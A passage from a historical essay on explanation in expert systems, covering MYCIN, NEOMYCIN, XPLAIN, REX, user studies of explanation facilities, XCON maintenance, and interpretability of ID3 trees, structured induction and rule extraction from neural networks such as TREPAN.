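Clancey considered rewriting the rules so that the program would reason through the causal steps, but rejected the idea. Doctors usually cannot observe how a bacterium entered the body or the route it took, and have to infer those steps from the diagnosis. Experienced doctors go straight from the evidence to a likely organism, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. Students need the causal model to understand a new rule, but would be slow at diagnosis if they always reasoned through it. On this view, a program needs one body of knowledge for solving problems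 and another, partly overlapping, for explaining the solutions.

Clancey wrote a small program to show what the second body could look like. It restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general account of infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel to a site, multiply there and cause symptoms. For the rule linking alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the throat and mouth reach the lungs and leaves the patient more open to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* commonly lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

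Clancey criticized the whole project more severely in his 1993 retrospective. In the 1970s he had labelled his print-out of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." He and his colleagues had treated knowledge as something to transfer from the expert's head to the program and then to the student. With hindsight, he would first have given medical students MYCIN itself and challenged them to find cases where it failed and explain why.

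### NEOMYCIN and the plan behind the questions

Clancey's own solution was NEOMYCIN, a reworking of MYCIN that dealt with strategy and structure. He had begun it by the autumn of 1979. The material came partly from tapes of Tim Beckett, a Stanford doctor known as a good teacher. Beckett interrupted students with advice that contained hardly any medical terms, such as to ask general questions early, or to avoid "leaving out the important things on top" before going into detail about infections.

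NEOMYCIN stored such advice in about 75 *metarules*, rules about how to use the medical knowledge, grouped into about 30 tasks such as testing a hypothesis. None of the metarules mentions a disease. Under one of them, the program should pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the unusual causes in its medical knowledge and finds, among others, the gram-negative rods. A low white blood cell count would be evidence for these, but NEOMYCIN's strategy also includes asking general questions before specific ones, so it first asks whether anything has weakened the patient's defences.

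Davis had already used metarules in MYCIN, but his were about particular diseases. In cases of pelvic abscess, one of them gave rules about one family of bacteria priority over rules about another. This metarule was based on the principle of considering common causes first, but it didn't state the principle, so a student reading it would not have found it there.

*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) shows how NEOMYCIN's design changed the answers to WHY and HOW. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient, Mary, had been in hospital recently and the user typed WHY, it answered that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking generally into her medical history, and that some general questions remained. MYCIN would have printed a rule about an organism. When the user typed WHY after a question about fever, NEOMYCIN answered that it was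 trying to decide whether Mary had an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. The user could also ask for the same answer in abstract terms, without mention of Mary or fever.

NEOMYCIN produced these answers in much the same way as MYCIN. Each metarule had a condition and an action. WHY printed the current task and the condition that had led to the question, HOW printed the actions, and a log of the consultation supplied the details. The explanations still restated the program's steps, but they improved because Clancey had rebuilt the program with steps that were more useful to restate.

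NEOMYCIN's explanations still had limits. In trials, Hasling and colleagues found that people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy. NEOMYCIN also could not explain the order of its metarules, so part of MYCIN's old problem remained. Clancey had chosen not to store support in NEOMYCIN, partly because it looked like a "bottomless pit", while strategy and structure looked like a bounded subject. NEOMYCIN could therefore explain why it was looking into a patient's defences, but not how steroids weaken them.

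### XPLAIN and the reasons behind a program

William Swartout, at MIT, concentrated on support. His test case was the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which helped doctors set doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. The toxic dose is not much larger than the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive than others, so the program checked for factors that increase sensitivity and lowered the dose if it found any.

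An early version produced explanations by translating its code into English, as MYCIN did. Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, shows the program's explanation of how it checked a patient's thyroid function. Most of the steps describe moving entries between internal lists. One sets a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, but none states plainly that the patient will get a smaller dose. The programmer had to spell out this record-keeping for the computer, so it also appeared in the explanation given to the doctor.

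In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and junior doctors run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. Their questions fell into three groups:

- Some concerned method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. The program could answer these.
- Some asked for a justification. One user wanted to know the reason for a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout replied that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program had no such answer.
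- Others concerned the meaning of the program's own questions. One user did not know whether "stable" kidney function included function that was abnormal but steady.

The trials were informal and Swartout did not analyse them formally, but they show that users asked for reasons that restating the code could not supply.

Clancey had used "explain" and "justify" almost interchangeably. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, separates describing what a program did from justifying it. He compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe and make a cake rise without knowing what the baking powder is for. Whoever wrote the recipe presumably did know. Similarly, the programmer of an expert system uses medical reasons while writing it but leaves them out of the code.

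Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and keep a record of its reasons. XPLAIN, the system that did this, drew on two stores of knowledge. The *domain model* held facts, such as which conditions cause which effects. The *domain principles* held general methods of treatment. For the part of the advisor that guards against poisoning, XPLAIN worked as follows:

1. It began with the goal of administering digitalis and broke this into smaller goals, one of which was to anticipate toxicity.
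2. It found a principle for that goal. In general terms, if a finding in the patient can cause a dangerous effect that too much of the drug can also cause, then the program should reduce the dose when the finding is present.
3. It looked for facts in the domain model that fitted the principle. Too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. High calcium and low potassium in the blood can do the same, so there were two matches.
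4. It wrote a piece of program for each match: reduce the dose if calcium is high, and reduce it if potassium is low. It then joined the pieces so that a patient with both problems would get both reductions.
5. It continued to break down the goals until it reached operations built into the system, and saved the whole tree of goals.

When the finished advisor asked for the patient's potassium level and the user typed "why", XPLAIN located that question in the tree. It answered with the goal (anticipating toxicity), the causal facts from step 3 and the resulting action. If the user then asked why the advisor had asked for the calcium level, XPLAIN gave a shorter answer that noted the similarity to potassium. It left record-keeping steps out of its explanations because the principles marked which steps mattered medically.

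These explanations are faithful to the reasoning XPLAIN did when it wrote the digitalis program, whereas MYCIN's WHY reported a rule that was running at that moment. The finished digitalis program never reasoned about fibrillation while advising on a patient, because XPLAIN had already done so. The user received the actual reason a step existed, which answered the question about the temporary reduction. If a fact in the domain model was wrong, XPLAIN would give it as the reason, and the user would at least have a chance of spotting the error.

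This approach required somebody to write down the facts and principles in a form from which a computer could write a program. Swartout had at first planned to record the derivation by hand. He set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, including choosing between alternative designs and recovering from dead ends, and XPLAIN rewrote major portions, but not all, of the old advisor. Its explanations were also limited by what its model contained. The simplified model that Swartout prints has an arrow from low potassium to the disturbance of the heart's pacing, but no underlying mechanism to explain that link.

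Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California in the Explainable Expert Systems project, with Robert Neches and Johanna Moore. Like his earlier work, the project derived the expert system from explicit knowledge and saved the derivation. It also represented the definitions of terms, which are relevant to questions like the one about stable kidney function. Moore and Swartout then worked on dialogue that would let a user who had not understood an answer ask again and get a different one. Clancey later cited their 1989 paper for the view that the user and the program construct an explanation together. He wrote that he had missed this because he had thought of the program as an omniscient expert.

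### Fitting the explanation to the user

A program that stores a full chain of causes can easily give the user too much of it. Wallis, working with MYCIN's designer Shortliffe, tried to have the program choose the right links and level of detail for each person. Davis's numbered version of WHY had let users skip several steps at once, but Wallis and Shortliffe (1982) mention in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge* that it was seldom used because users had to specify the level of detail themselves.

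In their prototype, every concept has a complexity score and an importance score. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions a concept if its complexity lies between the user's expertise and two points above it. It always mentions the two ends of the chain, and it adds any concept whose importance is at least two points above the user's expertise. The table applies these rules to the question of how an overactive parathyroid gland causes kidney stones.

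| Concept, from cause to effect | Complexity | Importance | Shown at expertise 3 | Shown at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid gland | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic AMP, a chemical messenger | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More activity in cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
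| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The less expert user learns that the gland raises calcium in the blood, which causes stones. If that user asks for more detail, the upper limit on complexity rises by two points, which adds bone breakdown and urinary calcium to the explanation. The more expert user sees those steps from the start. High blood calcium is too simple to meet the expert's complexity threshold, but it stays in because it is important to the argument.

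The method shortens an explanation without adding new material, because every concept it shows comes from the stored chain. Its main weakness is that the system's builder had to assign the scores by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe point out that the same biochemical detail may be vital for one disease and irrelevant to another, and they left calculating the scores automatically to future research. A single number for expertise is also crude, since a heart specialist may know little about glands.

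### REX and the separate account

By the end of the 1980s, there was a fair amount of agreement that rule traces were more useful to developers than to most users. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, judged that edited traces helped people debug a knowledge base but were of limited value to most users. Wick and Thompson (1989), in *Reconstructive Explanation*, made the same complaint but drew a more radical conclusion, arguing that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning substantially and add information to support the result. They therefore treated explanation as a separate problem that required its own knowledge of the subject, and developed the idea further in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (1992).

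Their system, REX, put this into practice. After another program reached a conclusion, REX built a separate account for the user of how the evidence led there. REX had enough knowledge to solve the original problem itself. Clancey's analysis gives this design some support. If experts diagnose by quick associations and then use causal arguments to check the result, a program might reasonably do the same. The account can follow the order in which a person would best understand the case, regardless of the order in which the rules fired.

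*Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (Kühn and Birk, 1993) applied the approach to a German project on machining metal parts. The extra knowledge in its tool included informal notes, which could be linked to formal rules to give the reasons for them. For a rule that limits the speed and feed of the cutting tool on cast iron, the note was "otherwise high tool wear". The planning program did not use the note, but it was useful to a machinist who asked "why?" Because the tool did not consult the program's trace, it could also justify a plan that a human had drawn up.

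These explanations were clearer but less faithful to the program's actual reasoning. Davis had refused to tidy up MYCIN's explanations because doing so would hide faults, and a reconstructed account can hide them completely. Suppose a typing error had changed the tetracycline rule from "under 8" to "under 80", and the patient is five. A rule trace would print "under 80", and any doctor would see the mistake. In a reconstructed account, the doctor would instead read that the drug discolours children's teeth, which is true, clearer than the rule, and a valid reason to withhold the drug from this child. But the doctor would not learn that the program would also withhold it from a 40-year-old.

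How serious this is depends on what the user has to decide. A doctor treating the five-year-old needs a sound reason for the prescription, which the reconstructed account provides, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on the program for the next patient needs to know how it reached its answer. Kühn and Birk draw a similar distinction. Engineers checking that a system works correctly need the trace, while end users mostly want to know whether the solution is adequate, and for them it may be best to ignore the trace. Kühn and Birk also ask whether a merely reconstructive explanation deceives the user. It does if the user takes it for a record of the program's reasoning, which is an easy mistake when the explanation appears on the same screen in reply to "why".

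Kühn and Birk also saw an advantage in the separation, because an explainer that ignores the trace can check the solution independently. If it finds no good argument for a plan, the plan may be flawed. But the check was not fully independent, since their planner and explainer used the same knowledge base, and an error there could affect both.

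## How much explanation the users of expert systems needed

The complaints that led Clancey and Swartout to rebuild their programs came from small groups of students and doctors. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked a larger group what they would want from a program that gave medical advice. Of the 146 physicians who answered, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing that Stanford held in August 1980, and they filled in the questionnaire before it began. The other 61 were Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors who had not signed up. They came from a random sample of 149, of whom 41% replied. Nearly half of the 146 had no experience of computing.

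### What physicians asked for

The questionnaire listed 15 demands that a physician might make of such a program. Respondents rated each one on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Teach and Shortliffe converted the ratings into scores from −2 to +2. The table gives the average scores for 11 of the demands.

| The program should… | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnoses and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
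| Be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 |
| Show common sense | 0.75 |
| Simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| Greatly reduce what physicians must learn and remember | −0.08 |
| Never make a mistake in planning treatment | −0.25 |
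| Never make a wrong diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation came first, and the scores did not differ significantly between one group of physicians and another. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave advice dogmatically, however accurate it was. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the MYCIN team called good explanations "the most important requirement" for an acceptable system. (They gave the number of physicians as 200, not 146.)

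The survey does not quite support that reading. Physicians scored each demand separately, so they never had to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was more often right. Both statements about accuracy described a program that never made a mistake, which a doctor could think unreasonable while still caring more about accuracy than about anything else on the list. The statement about explanation also did not specify whether the program should show its rule, give the reason behind the rule or summarise the whole case.

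The survey measured what physicians said they wanted, and many programs offered much less. Lacave and Díez (2004) found in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* that real applications seldom used the methods researchers had developed, and that most expert systems of the day gave worse explanations than MYCIN had. *History*, a thesis chapter on expert-system explanations, notes that two famous early systems, Internist and Macsyma, had no explanation facility. Their users may not have needed one, or may have wanted one that was never provided.

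MYCIN gave its users explanations but did not always answer the question they meant to ask. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group examined some of the program's poor answers and found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what the conversation had already covered. MYCIN answered each question without taking the earlier conversation into account.

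### Acceptance of the advice

In *An experimental investigation of the use of explanations provided by knowledge-based systems* (1993), Dhaliwal observed that builders had taken the need for explanations for granted since MYCIN. He knew of no evidence that people used the explanations or benefited from them. Several researchers looked for such evidence in the 1990s, often by studying accountants and financial analysts, whose judgements have serious consequences and are hard to check.

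In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) showed 20 practising auditors the conclusions of a simulated expert system, with three types of explanation: a rule trace like MYCIN's, a justification, and an account of strategy like NEOMYCIN's. Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the conclusions, and justification changed their attitudes most.

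A dissertation, *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, also found that justification had a strong influence. Whether the system justified its advice affected even how easy people found it to use, although the two have no obvious connection. People may have formed a general impression of the system that influenced all their answers.

Ye and Johnson measured changes in belief. An auditor who becomes more confident after reading a good reason may have checked the argument and found it sound, or may only have found it persuasive. The difference matters most when the advice is wrong, and Ye and Johnson describe auditing as a field where people cannot easily verify whether a decision was correct.

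A larger experiment from 2006 has the same difficulty. It used INSOLVE, a working expert system that advises accountants on whether a company in financial distress should keep trading. The participants were 64 partners and managers and 82 less senior staff, all insolvency professionals. They were more likely to follow INSOLVE's recommendation when they had an explanation facility. Among the partners and managers, those who opened more explanations of a recommendation followed it more closely. They may well have been checking the reasoning, since they were the people best able to find fault with it, but their agreement with INSOLVE doesn't confirm that.

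Junior and senior staff also wanted different kinds of explanation. According to Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, junior staff chose more definitions and more guidance on how to do the task, while senior staff chose more explanations of why the system had recommended a course of action and what information it had used. In *Explanation in Knowledge-Based Systems*, Schraagen (1990) had reviewed earlier research for the Dutch navy, which was planning a system to advise on damage control aboard frigates. Schraagen similarly concluded that how people used an explanation facility depended largely on what they already knew.

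### Accuracy and checking

Dhaliwal's own experiment measured how accurately eighty novices and experts made judgements under uncertainty using a financial analysis system. Some explanations came before the system's advice and gave general guidance on the information it used, while others came afterwards and accounted for the advice. Participants who opened more of the later explanations made more accurate judgements but did not rate the explanations as more useful. Those who opened more of the earlier ones rated them as more useful but were no more accurate, so users' ratings would have misled a designer deciding which kind to keep.

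Participants chose how many explanations to open, so the more careful ones may have both opened more and judged better. Dhaliwal also found that people opened the fewest explanations when they strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with the system. People who agree have little reason to read an explanation. But when people strongly disagree, either they or the system is wrong, and the explanation might show which.

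*An experimental study of the use and effects of hypertext-based explanations* (Mao, 1995) tested whether making explanations easier to reach helped users. Twenty-six experienced professionals and 29 accounting students worked on a realistic financial analysis problem, using one of two systems that contained the same information. One system presented it as ordinary text, and the other as hypertext with links to explanations of the underlying subject. With hypertext, both novices and experts requested more of these deeper explanations, and their decisions were significantly more accurate.

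Mao also recorded participants thinking aloud. Some had trouble understanding the system's recommendations without the deeper explanations, which helped most when a recommendation involved an unfamiliar concept. These users needed to be taught something about the subject before they could evaluate the advice. This is probably the best evidence from the period that such teaching improved a decision, although it comes from a single problem.

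Explanations can make users more accurate without leading them to check the system's advice. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a professional working alone is right in 70. If explanations persuade the professional to accept every recommendation, the professional will be right in 80 cases but will catch none of the system's 20 errors. To find out whether explanations help people check advice, an experimenter has to look separately at the cases where the advice was wrong.

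In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the research and concluded that explanations matter to users when something in the output looks wrong, when they want to learn, and when they lack specific knowledge they need for the task. Well-designed explanations had improved users' performance, learning and opinions of the system. But people would not use explanations that took too much effort to get, and the dissertation on variations in explanation suggests that even one keystroke may affect whether they do. Gregor and Benbasat therefore recommended showing explanations automatically where this would not get in the way.

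They also expected an explanation to be more persuasive if it followed the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. In this model a claim rests on data, a *warrant* connects the data to the claim, and *backing* supports the warrant. For MYCIN's steroids rule, the data are the patient's meningitis and steroid treatment, the claim is *E. coli*, the warrant is the rule itself, and the backing is the effect of steroids on immunity, which the rule leaves out.

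### Learning the subject

Arnold and colleagues tested learning more directly, in a three-day course for insolvency staff who had worked in the field for 21 months on average. The 67 who finished it used INSOLVE to work through real cases reconstructed on a computer. Before and after the course, each arranged 25 pieces of information about a company on a screen, placing related items close together. The researchers scored each arrangement against a composite from 14 experts. A score of 1 meant a perfect match, and they regarded anything above 0.3 as strong agreement.

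For some of the trainees, INSOLVE displayed explanations automatically, first definitions, then rule traces, and then strategy as the course progressed. The others had to request them. INSOLVE also displayed the 25 items either in alphabetical order or in the experts' arrangement.

| Explanations | Layout of the items | Score after the course | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | Alphabetical | 0.197 | −0.015 |
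| Automatic | Alphabetical | 0.248 | +0.018 |
| On request | Experts' arrangement | 0.272 | +0.024 |
| Automatic | Experts' arrangement | 0.274 | +0.036 |

Averaged over both layouts, trainees with automatic explanations scored 0.261 and the others 0.236. This is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten (p = 0.10). Each session of the course used only one version of INSOLVE, and firms chose their sessions, so the groups may have differed from the start in ways the first test did not detect. The layout had a clearer effect (p = 0.01), but the experts' arrangement was also the answer to the final test, and the trainees with that layout had seen it for three days.

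The experiment compared two ways of delivering explanations and had no group without them. But the trainees in the first row, who could open an explanation whenever they liked, ended the course on average slightly further from the experts than they began. Making explanations available was evidently not enough to teach them how experts organise the subject.

Arnold and colleagues worried about people who rely on a system and never learn to do the work. They cite a 2008 experiment by McCall and colleagues in which novices did better than their peers with a computer system's help, but significantly worse once the experimenters took it away. A user can follow good advice for years, and be satisfied with its reasons, without getting better at the job.

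### Rules that outgrew their maintainers

The people who maintained expert systems also needed to understand them. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used a system called XCON to work out how the parts of a customer's order should fit together. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it had become increasingly hard to change. DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, and was rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

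Reading each rule separately does not solve this problem, because a rule's effect can depend on other rules. PUFF's 55 rules form 1,485 pairs, which a patient engineer could check one at a time, but XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million. In most of those pairs the rules don't affect each other, but anyone who changes a rule has to know which ones do. A rule trace is of limited help because it shows only the rules that fired in one case, and the change may cause trouble in another. Long traces are also hard to follow. Lacave and Díez observe that it was very difficult to get a coherent argument out of MYCIN when many rules were chained together.

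DEC had to change its rules because its products changed. Programs that apply the law have to change whenever the law does, and Bench-Capon and Coenen note in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (1992) that the law changes at irregular and unpredictable intervals. They thought the difficulty of keeping up had limited the practical use of legal expert systems.

The French public bodies that could not explain their own rule systems had fallen behind in this way. Their programs calculate benefits, which requires no learned parameters and no very difficult reasoning. Berkouk and colleagues attribute the failure to the organisations. They argue that explaining a hand-written system means tracing the knowledge its programmers had in mind, but such a system rarely comes from one person or one clear intention. Suppose a line of code reduces the payment to households that first claimed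 before a certain date. Any programmer could say what the line does, but to tell a claimant why it applies, somebody would have to know which change in the law it came from and whether a later change should have removed it.

Under French law, a body that uses an algorithm to make a decision about an individual must be able to tell that person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the processing applied to them. The body may be unable to do this even if the code is perfectly legible.

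### Readable names

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that readable names can mislead. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND encourages everyone, including himself, to assume that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understands.

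DENDRAL, an early expert system that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory measurements, had a function called EXPLAIN. According to *History*, this function printed the values of some internal variables at the end of a run, and a chemist might have reconstructed a justification from them. Despite its name, it was not an explanation facility in the later sense.

The same test works on MYCIN. If its names were replaced, the rule for *Neisseria* would read "if G1 is G2 and G3 is G4, conclude that G5 is G6", and the program would run exactly as before. The medical meaning comes from the people who read the rule and type in the data. This is harmless for a term like "gram-negative", which doctors and laboratories all use in the same way, but riskier for a vaguer term, such as the "stable" kidney function that puzzled one of Swartout's users. The programmer has in effect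 translated the symbols into readable names in advance, and the reader has to trust that the translation is good.

### How far the claim holds

With that reservation, the claim that expert systems needed little explaining holds for individual rules. A specialist could usually read one without translation. INSOLVE's junior users did open definitions, but these explained terms that their seniors already used.

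The claim is wrong about the reasons behind the rules and about large collections of rules. The questions Swartout's users asked and the response of Ye and Johnson's auditors show that users needed those reasons. How much the reasons helped is less certain, since most of the experiments measured agreement or opinion, and the gains in accuracy came from financial analysis. The evidence from maintenance is stronger and does not depend on anyone's opinion of an explanation. Although people had written DEC's thousands of rules, the company still had to develop a new language to keep them manageable.

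## The first learned models that experts could not read, 1979–2011

Writing rules by hand was slow. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, put adequate progress at one tested rule per day of work, a rate at which XCON's 6,200 rules would have taken one person about 25 years. But experts who could not state their rules could usually still give the right answer in a particular case, and a program could then search for rules that fitted those answers. This is rule induction. In an early trial on diseases of soybean plants, an expert's hand-written rules diagnosed 83% of the test cases correctly, while rules induced from examples reached over 99%, according to Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*. (Michie was a director of a company that sold a rule-induction program.)

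The soybean experts could read the induced rules and check them in their heads, but chess experts could not do the same with the trees that a similar program produced for them.

### How ID3 builds a tree

Ross Quinlan published the program ID3 in 1979. It builds a decision tree from a list of cases, each described by a few attributes and labelled with the correct verdict. Each answer to a question in the tree leads to another question or to a verdict.

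Shapiro's introductory example is deciding whether to use an umbrella. The attributes are the weather (wet, dry or blustery), whether you are sheltered, and whether you are already soaked. These give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible situations, and the umbrella is worth using in only one, when it is wet and you are neither sheltered nor soaked.

In its standard form, ID3 starts with the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the verdict. If a fraction *p* of a group of cases has the verdict "use it", the uncertainty in bits is

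*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The uncertainty is 0 when all the cases agree and 1 when they divide equally. For the 12 situations it is 0.41. Suppose ID3 starts with the weather question. The dry and blustery groups then have no uncertainty left. One of the four wet situations calls for the umbrella, so that group's uncertainty is 0.81. The wet group holds a third of the cases, so the average is 0.27. Starting with either the shelter question or the one about being soaked would leave an average of 0.33. ID3 therefore uses the weather question first and repeats the calculation within the wet group. The other two questions tie there, so it uses whichever one the user listed first.

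Given a large collection of cases, ID3 builds a tree from a small sample and tests it on the rest. It adds some of the misclassified cases to the sample, builds a new tree, and repeats this until the tree classifies every case correctly. If the collection includes every possible case and the attributes can distinguish them, the final tree is always right. Chess endgames suited this method because a computer can work out the true result of every position when only a few pieces remain.

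### Correct trees that made no sense

Gaines (1995) writes in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs* that the trees were correct, but nobody could regard them as showing any knowledge of chess. He quotes Donald Michie on one ending for which ID3 had produced a perfect and efficient tree. Michie reported that chess experts found not even scattered glimmers of sense in it, "just a total blackout". Michie later proposed that the best learning systems should be able to teach people what they had learned.

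Experts could understand each question in the trees because they had suggested the attributes, but ID3 set the order of the questions by counting cases. At each point it used the question that best divided the remaining positions, even if no player would think of asking it then. It also gave no name to what the previous answers had established. A player who reached the twentieth question had to remember nineteen answers without knowing what they meant together.

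The order was also partly accidental. For the ending of king and pawn against king, Shapiro produced 128 trees by varying settings such as the size of the first sample and the random seed. All of them classified all 83,622 positions correctly, but they did not all use the same attributes, so the explanation for why a position was drawn could differ from one tree to another. ID3 did not favor trees that a chess player would find natural, because it chose questions only by how well they sorted the positions.

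### Building the tree from named parts

Shapiro thought this mattered in practice and cited a Dutch steel mill whose productivity dropped in 1975 after it installed automated controls. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs, so they stood back and intervened too late. That system had not learned from data, but Shapiro expected induced rules to create the same danger.

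With Timothy Niblett, he developed *structured induction*. An expert divides the problem into named subproblems and keeps dividing those until a programmer can code every remaining attribute. ID3 then builds a small decision tree for each subproblem, from the bottom up, and each finished tree serves as a single question in the tree above it.

The harder of Shapiro's two tests was a chess ending in which White has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The ending has 209,718 legal positions, and none of the books he consulted covered them. He allowed at most seven attributes in each tree. ID3 arranged the top-level questions as follows.

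| Question, in order | Result if yes | Positions settled |
|---|---|---|
| Can White safely capture the rook? | Won | 21,391 |
| Can Black exploit a simple delay to the pawn's promotion? | Not won | 43,663 |
| Does a black piece control the promotion square? | Not won | 36,081 |
| Is White in stalemate? | Not won | 48 |
| Can Black check first and then attack the king with the new queen behind it? | Not won | 101 |
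| None of these | Won | 108,434 |

A player can use this list as a checklist. To see what counts as a simple delay, the player can open the tree for that question, which lists five kinds, such as a threat of checkmate.

The complete solution had nine trees and 108 nodes. The trees that ID3 built for the same ending without the expert's divisions averaged about 96 nodes and took roughly 15% less computing to run. Since the readable version was larger, the comparison suggests that its readability came from the names and grouping rather than brevity.

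The expert's divisions also contained much of the knowledge. With them, ID3 needed 61 examples to reach a perfect solution, compared with 175 without them. When Shapiro gave it the same 61 examples but no divisions, its trees classified an average of 72% of positions correctly, compared with the 62% it would have scored by answering "won" every time.

He also attached an English question and answer to each step so the program could print its reasoning, much as MYCIN did. After ten weeks, 15 positions were still wrong. With these comments, he corrected them in under two hours. Similarly subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long to correct.

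In two positions where White was already checkmated, the program correctly answered "not won", but its comments gave a delay to the pawn as the reason, in one case because the white king was standing on the promotion square. The experts had supplied a question about checkmate, but ID3 had dropped it because other questions always led to the right result. A beginner reading the explanation would have learned that White had been delayed, but not that the game was over.

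The evidence that structured trees were readable came from the experts who helped build them. The chess master Danny Kopec, for instance, compared three versions of the printed comments and preferred the shortest. Gaines, however, found even the nine small trees fairly difficult to understand.

### Rules and exceptions instead of trees

Some researchers thought the tree structure was the problem. Cendrowska (1987) argued that the fault lay in ID3's basic strategy, and designed a program, PRISM, to induce separate rules. Suppose a treatment is right for patients who have A and B, and also for those who have C and D. Two rules state this completely, but a tree has to start everyone on the same question, say A, and then repeat the questions about C and D wherever A or B is absent. A patient who qualifies through C and D gets an explanation that begins with an irrelevant fact about A.

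Gaines tried a general rule with exceptions. In one set of 647 positions with a rook against a knight, 613 are safe, so his version starts by calling every position safe and then states the exceptions. He applied the method to Shapiro's ending without the expert's divisions and got a solution about as simple as the structured one. Like others at the time, he assumed that a smaller structure is easier to understand. Shapiro's trees, which were larger but clearer, give some reason to doubt this.

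Gaines points out that his result still relied on experts' knowledge, which was present in the 36 attributes. Each attribute described something a chess player could recognise on the board. A neural network, by contrast, may compute its own intermediate quantities, which have no names.

### If-then reasons from weights

In 1988, Stephen Gallant described connectionist expert systems, which used a small neural network as the knowledge base. A training procedure could set the network's weights from examples, so nobody had to write rules. Gallant's inference engine, MACIE, could still reason forwards from the data or backwards to choose questions for the user. It also justified its conclusions with if-then rules, even though the knowledge base contained none.

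An invented example shows how this is possible. One unit of the network decides whether a patient has an infection. Each symptom counts as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the unit multiplies these values by its weights, adds up the results and concludes "infection" if the total is above zero. The weights are 4 for fever, 3 for cough, 1 for headache and −2 for a rash. A patient with all four symptoms scores

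4 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 6

To explain a conclusion, the program adds up the symptoms that favour it, starting with the largest contribution, until the remaining symptoms could not overturn it. Fever contributes 4, but the other three symptoms could take away as much as 6. Fever and cough together contribute 7, and the other two could take away only 3, so the program can print "if fever and cough, then infection".

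This rule holds whatever the patient's other symptoms, so it is faithful to the unit's calculation. It does not explain why fever has a weight of 4.

The method also needs units with known meanings. If a unit's inputs come from other units that have no particular meaning, the extracted rule will be something like "if unit 7 and not unit 12, then infection", which a reader cannot interpret. Alexander and Mozer likewise extracted symbolic rules one unit at a time, hoping this would explain a network's behaviour and help transfer what it had learned. In a large network, unit-by-unit extraction would give the reader many rules about units without known meanings, and the reader would have to combine them to understand the network's answer at all.

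### TREPAN and the surrogate tree

By the mid-1990s researchers had trained accurate networks for many practical tasks, and Craven (1996) called them notoriously difficult to understand. His solution was to leave the weights alone and treat the network as a source of answers from which another program could learn. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, presented this program, TREPAN, which builds a decision tree as ID3 does but takes its labels from the network:

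1. It begins with a tree that has a single end point, or leaf.
2. It picks the leaf where a further question would probably do most to bring the tree into line with the network.
3. It collects the training cases that reach this leaf. If there are too few, it generates artificial ones that resemble the training data and satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf. It puts all of these cases to the network and records the answers.
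4. It chooses the question that best separates the network's answers. This can be about one attribute, or it can take the form "are at least two of these three conditions true?"
5. It adds the question and new leaves, and goes back to step 2. It stops dividing a leaf when the network gives almost all the cases there the same answer, and stops altogether when the tree reaches a size that the user has set.

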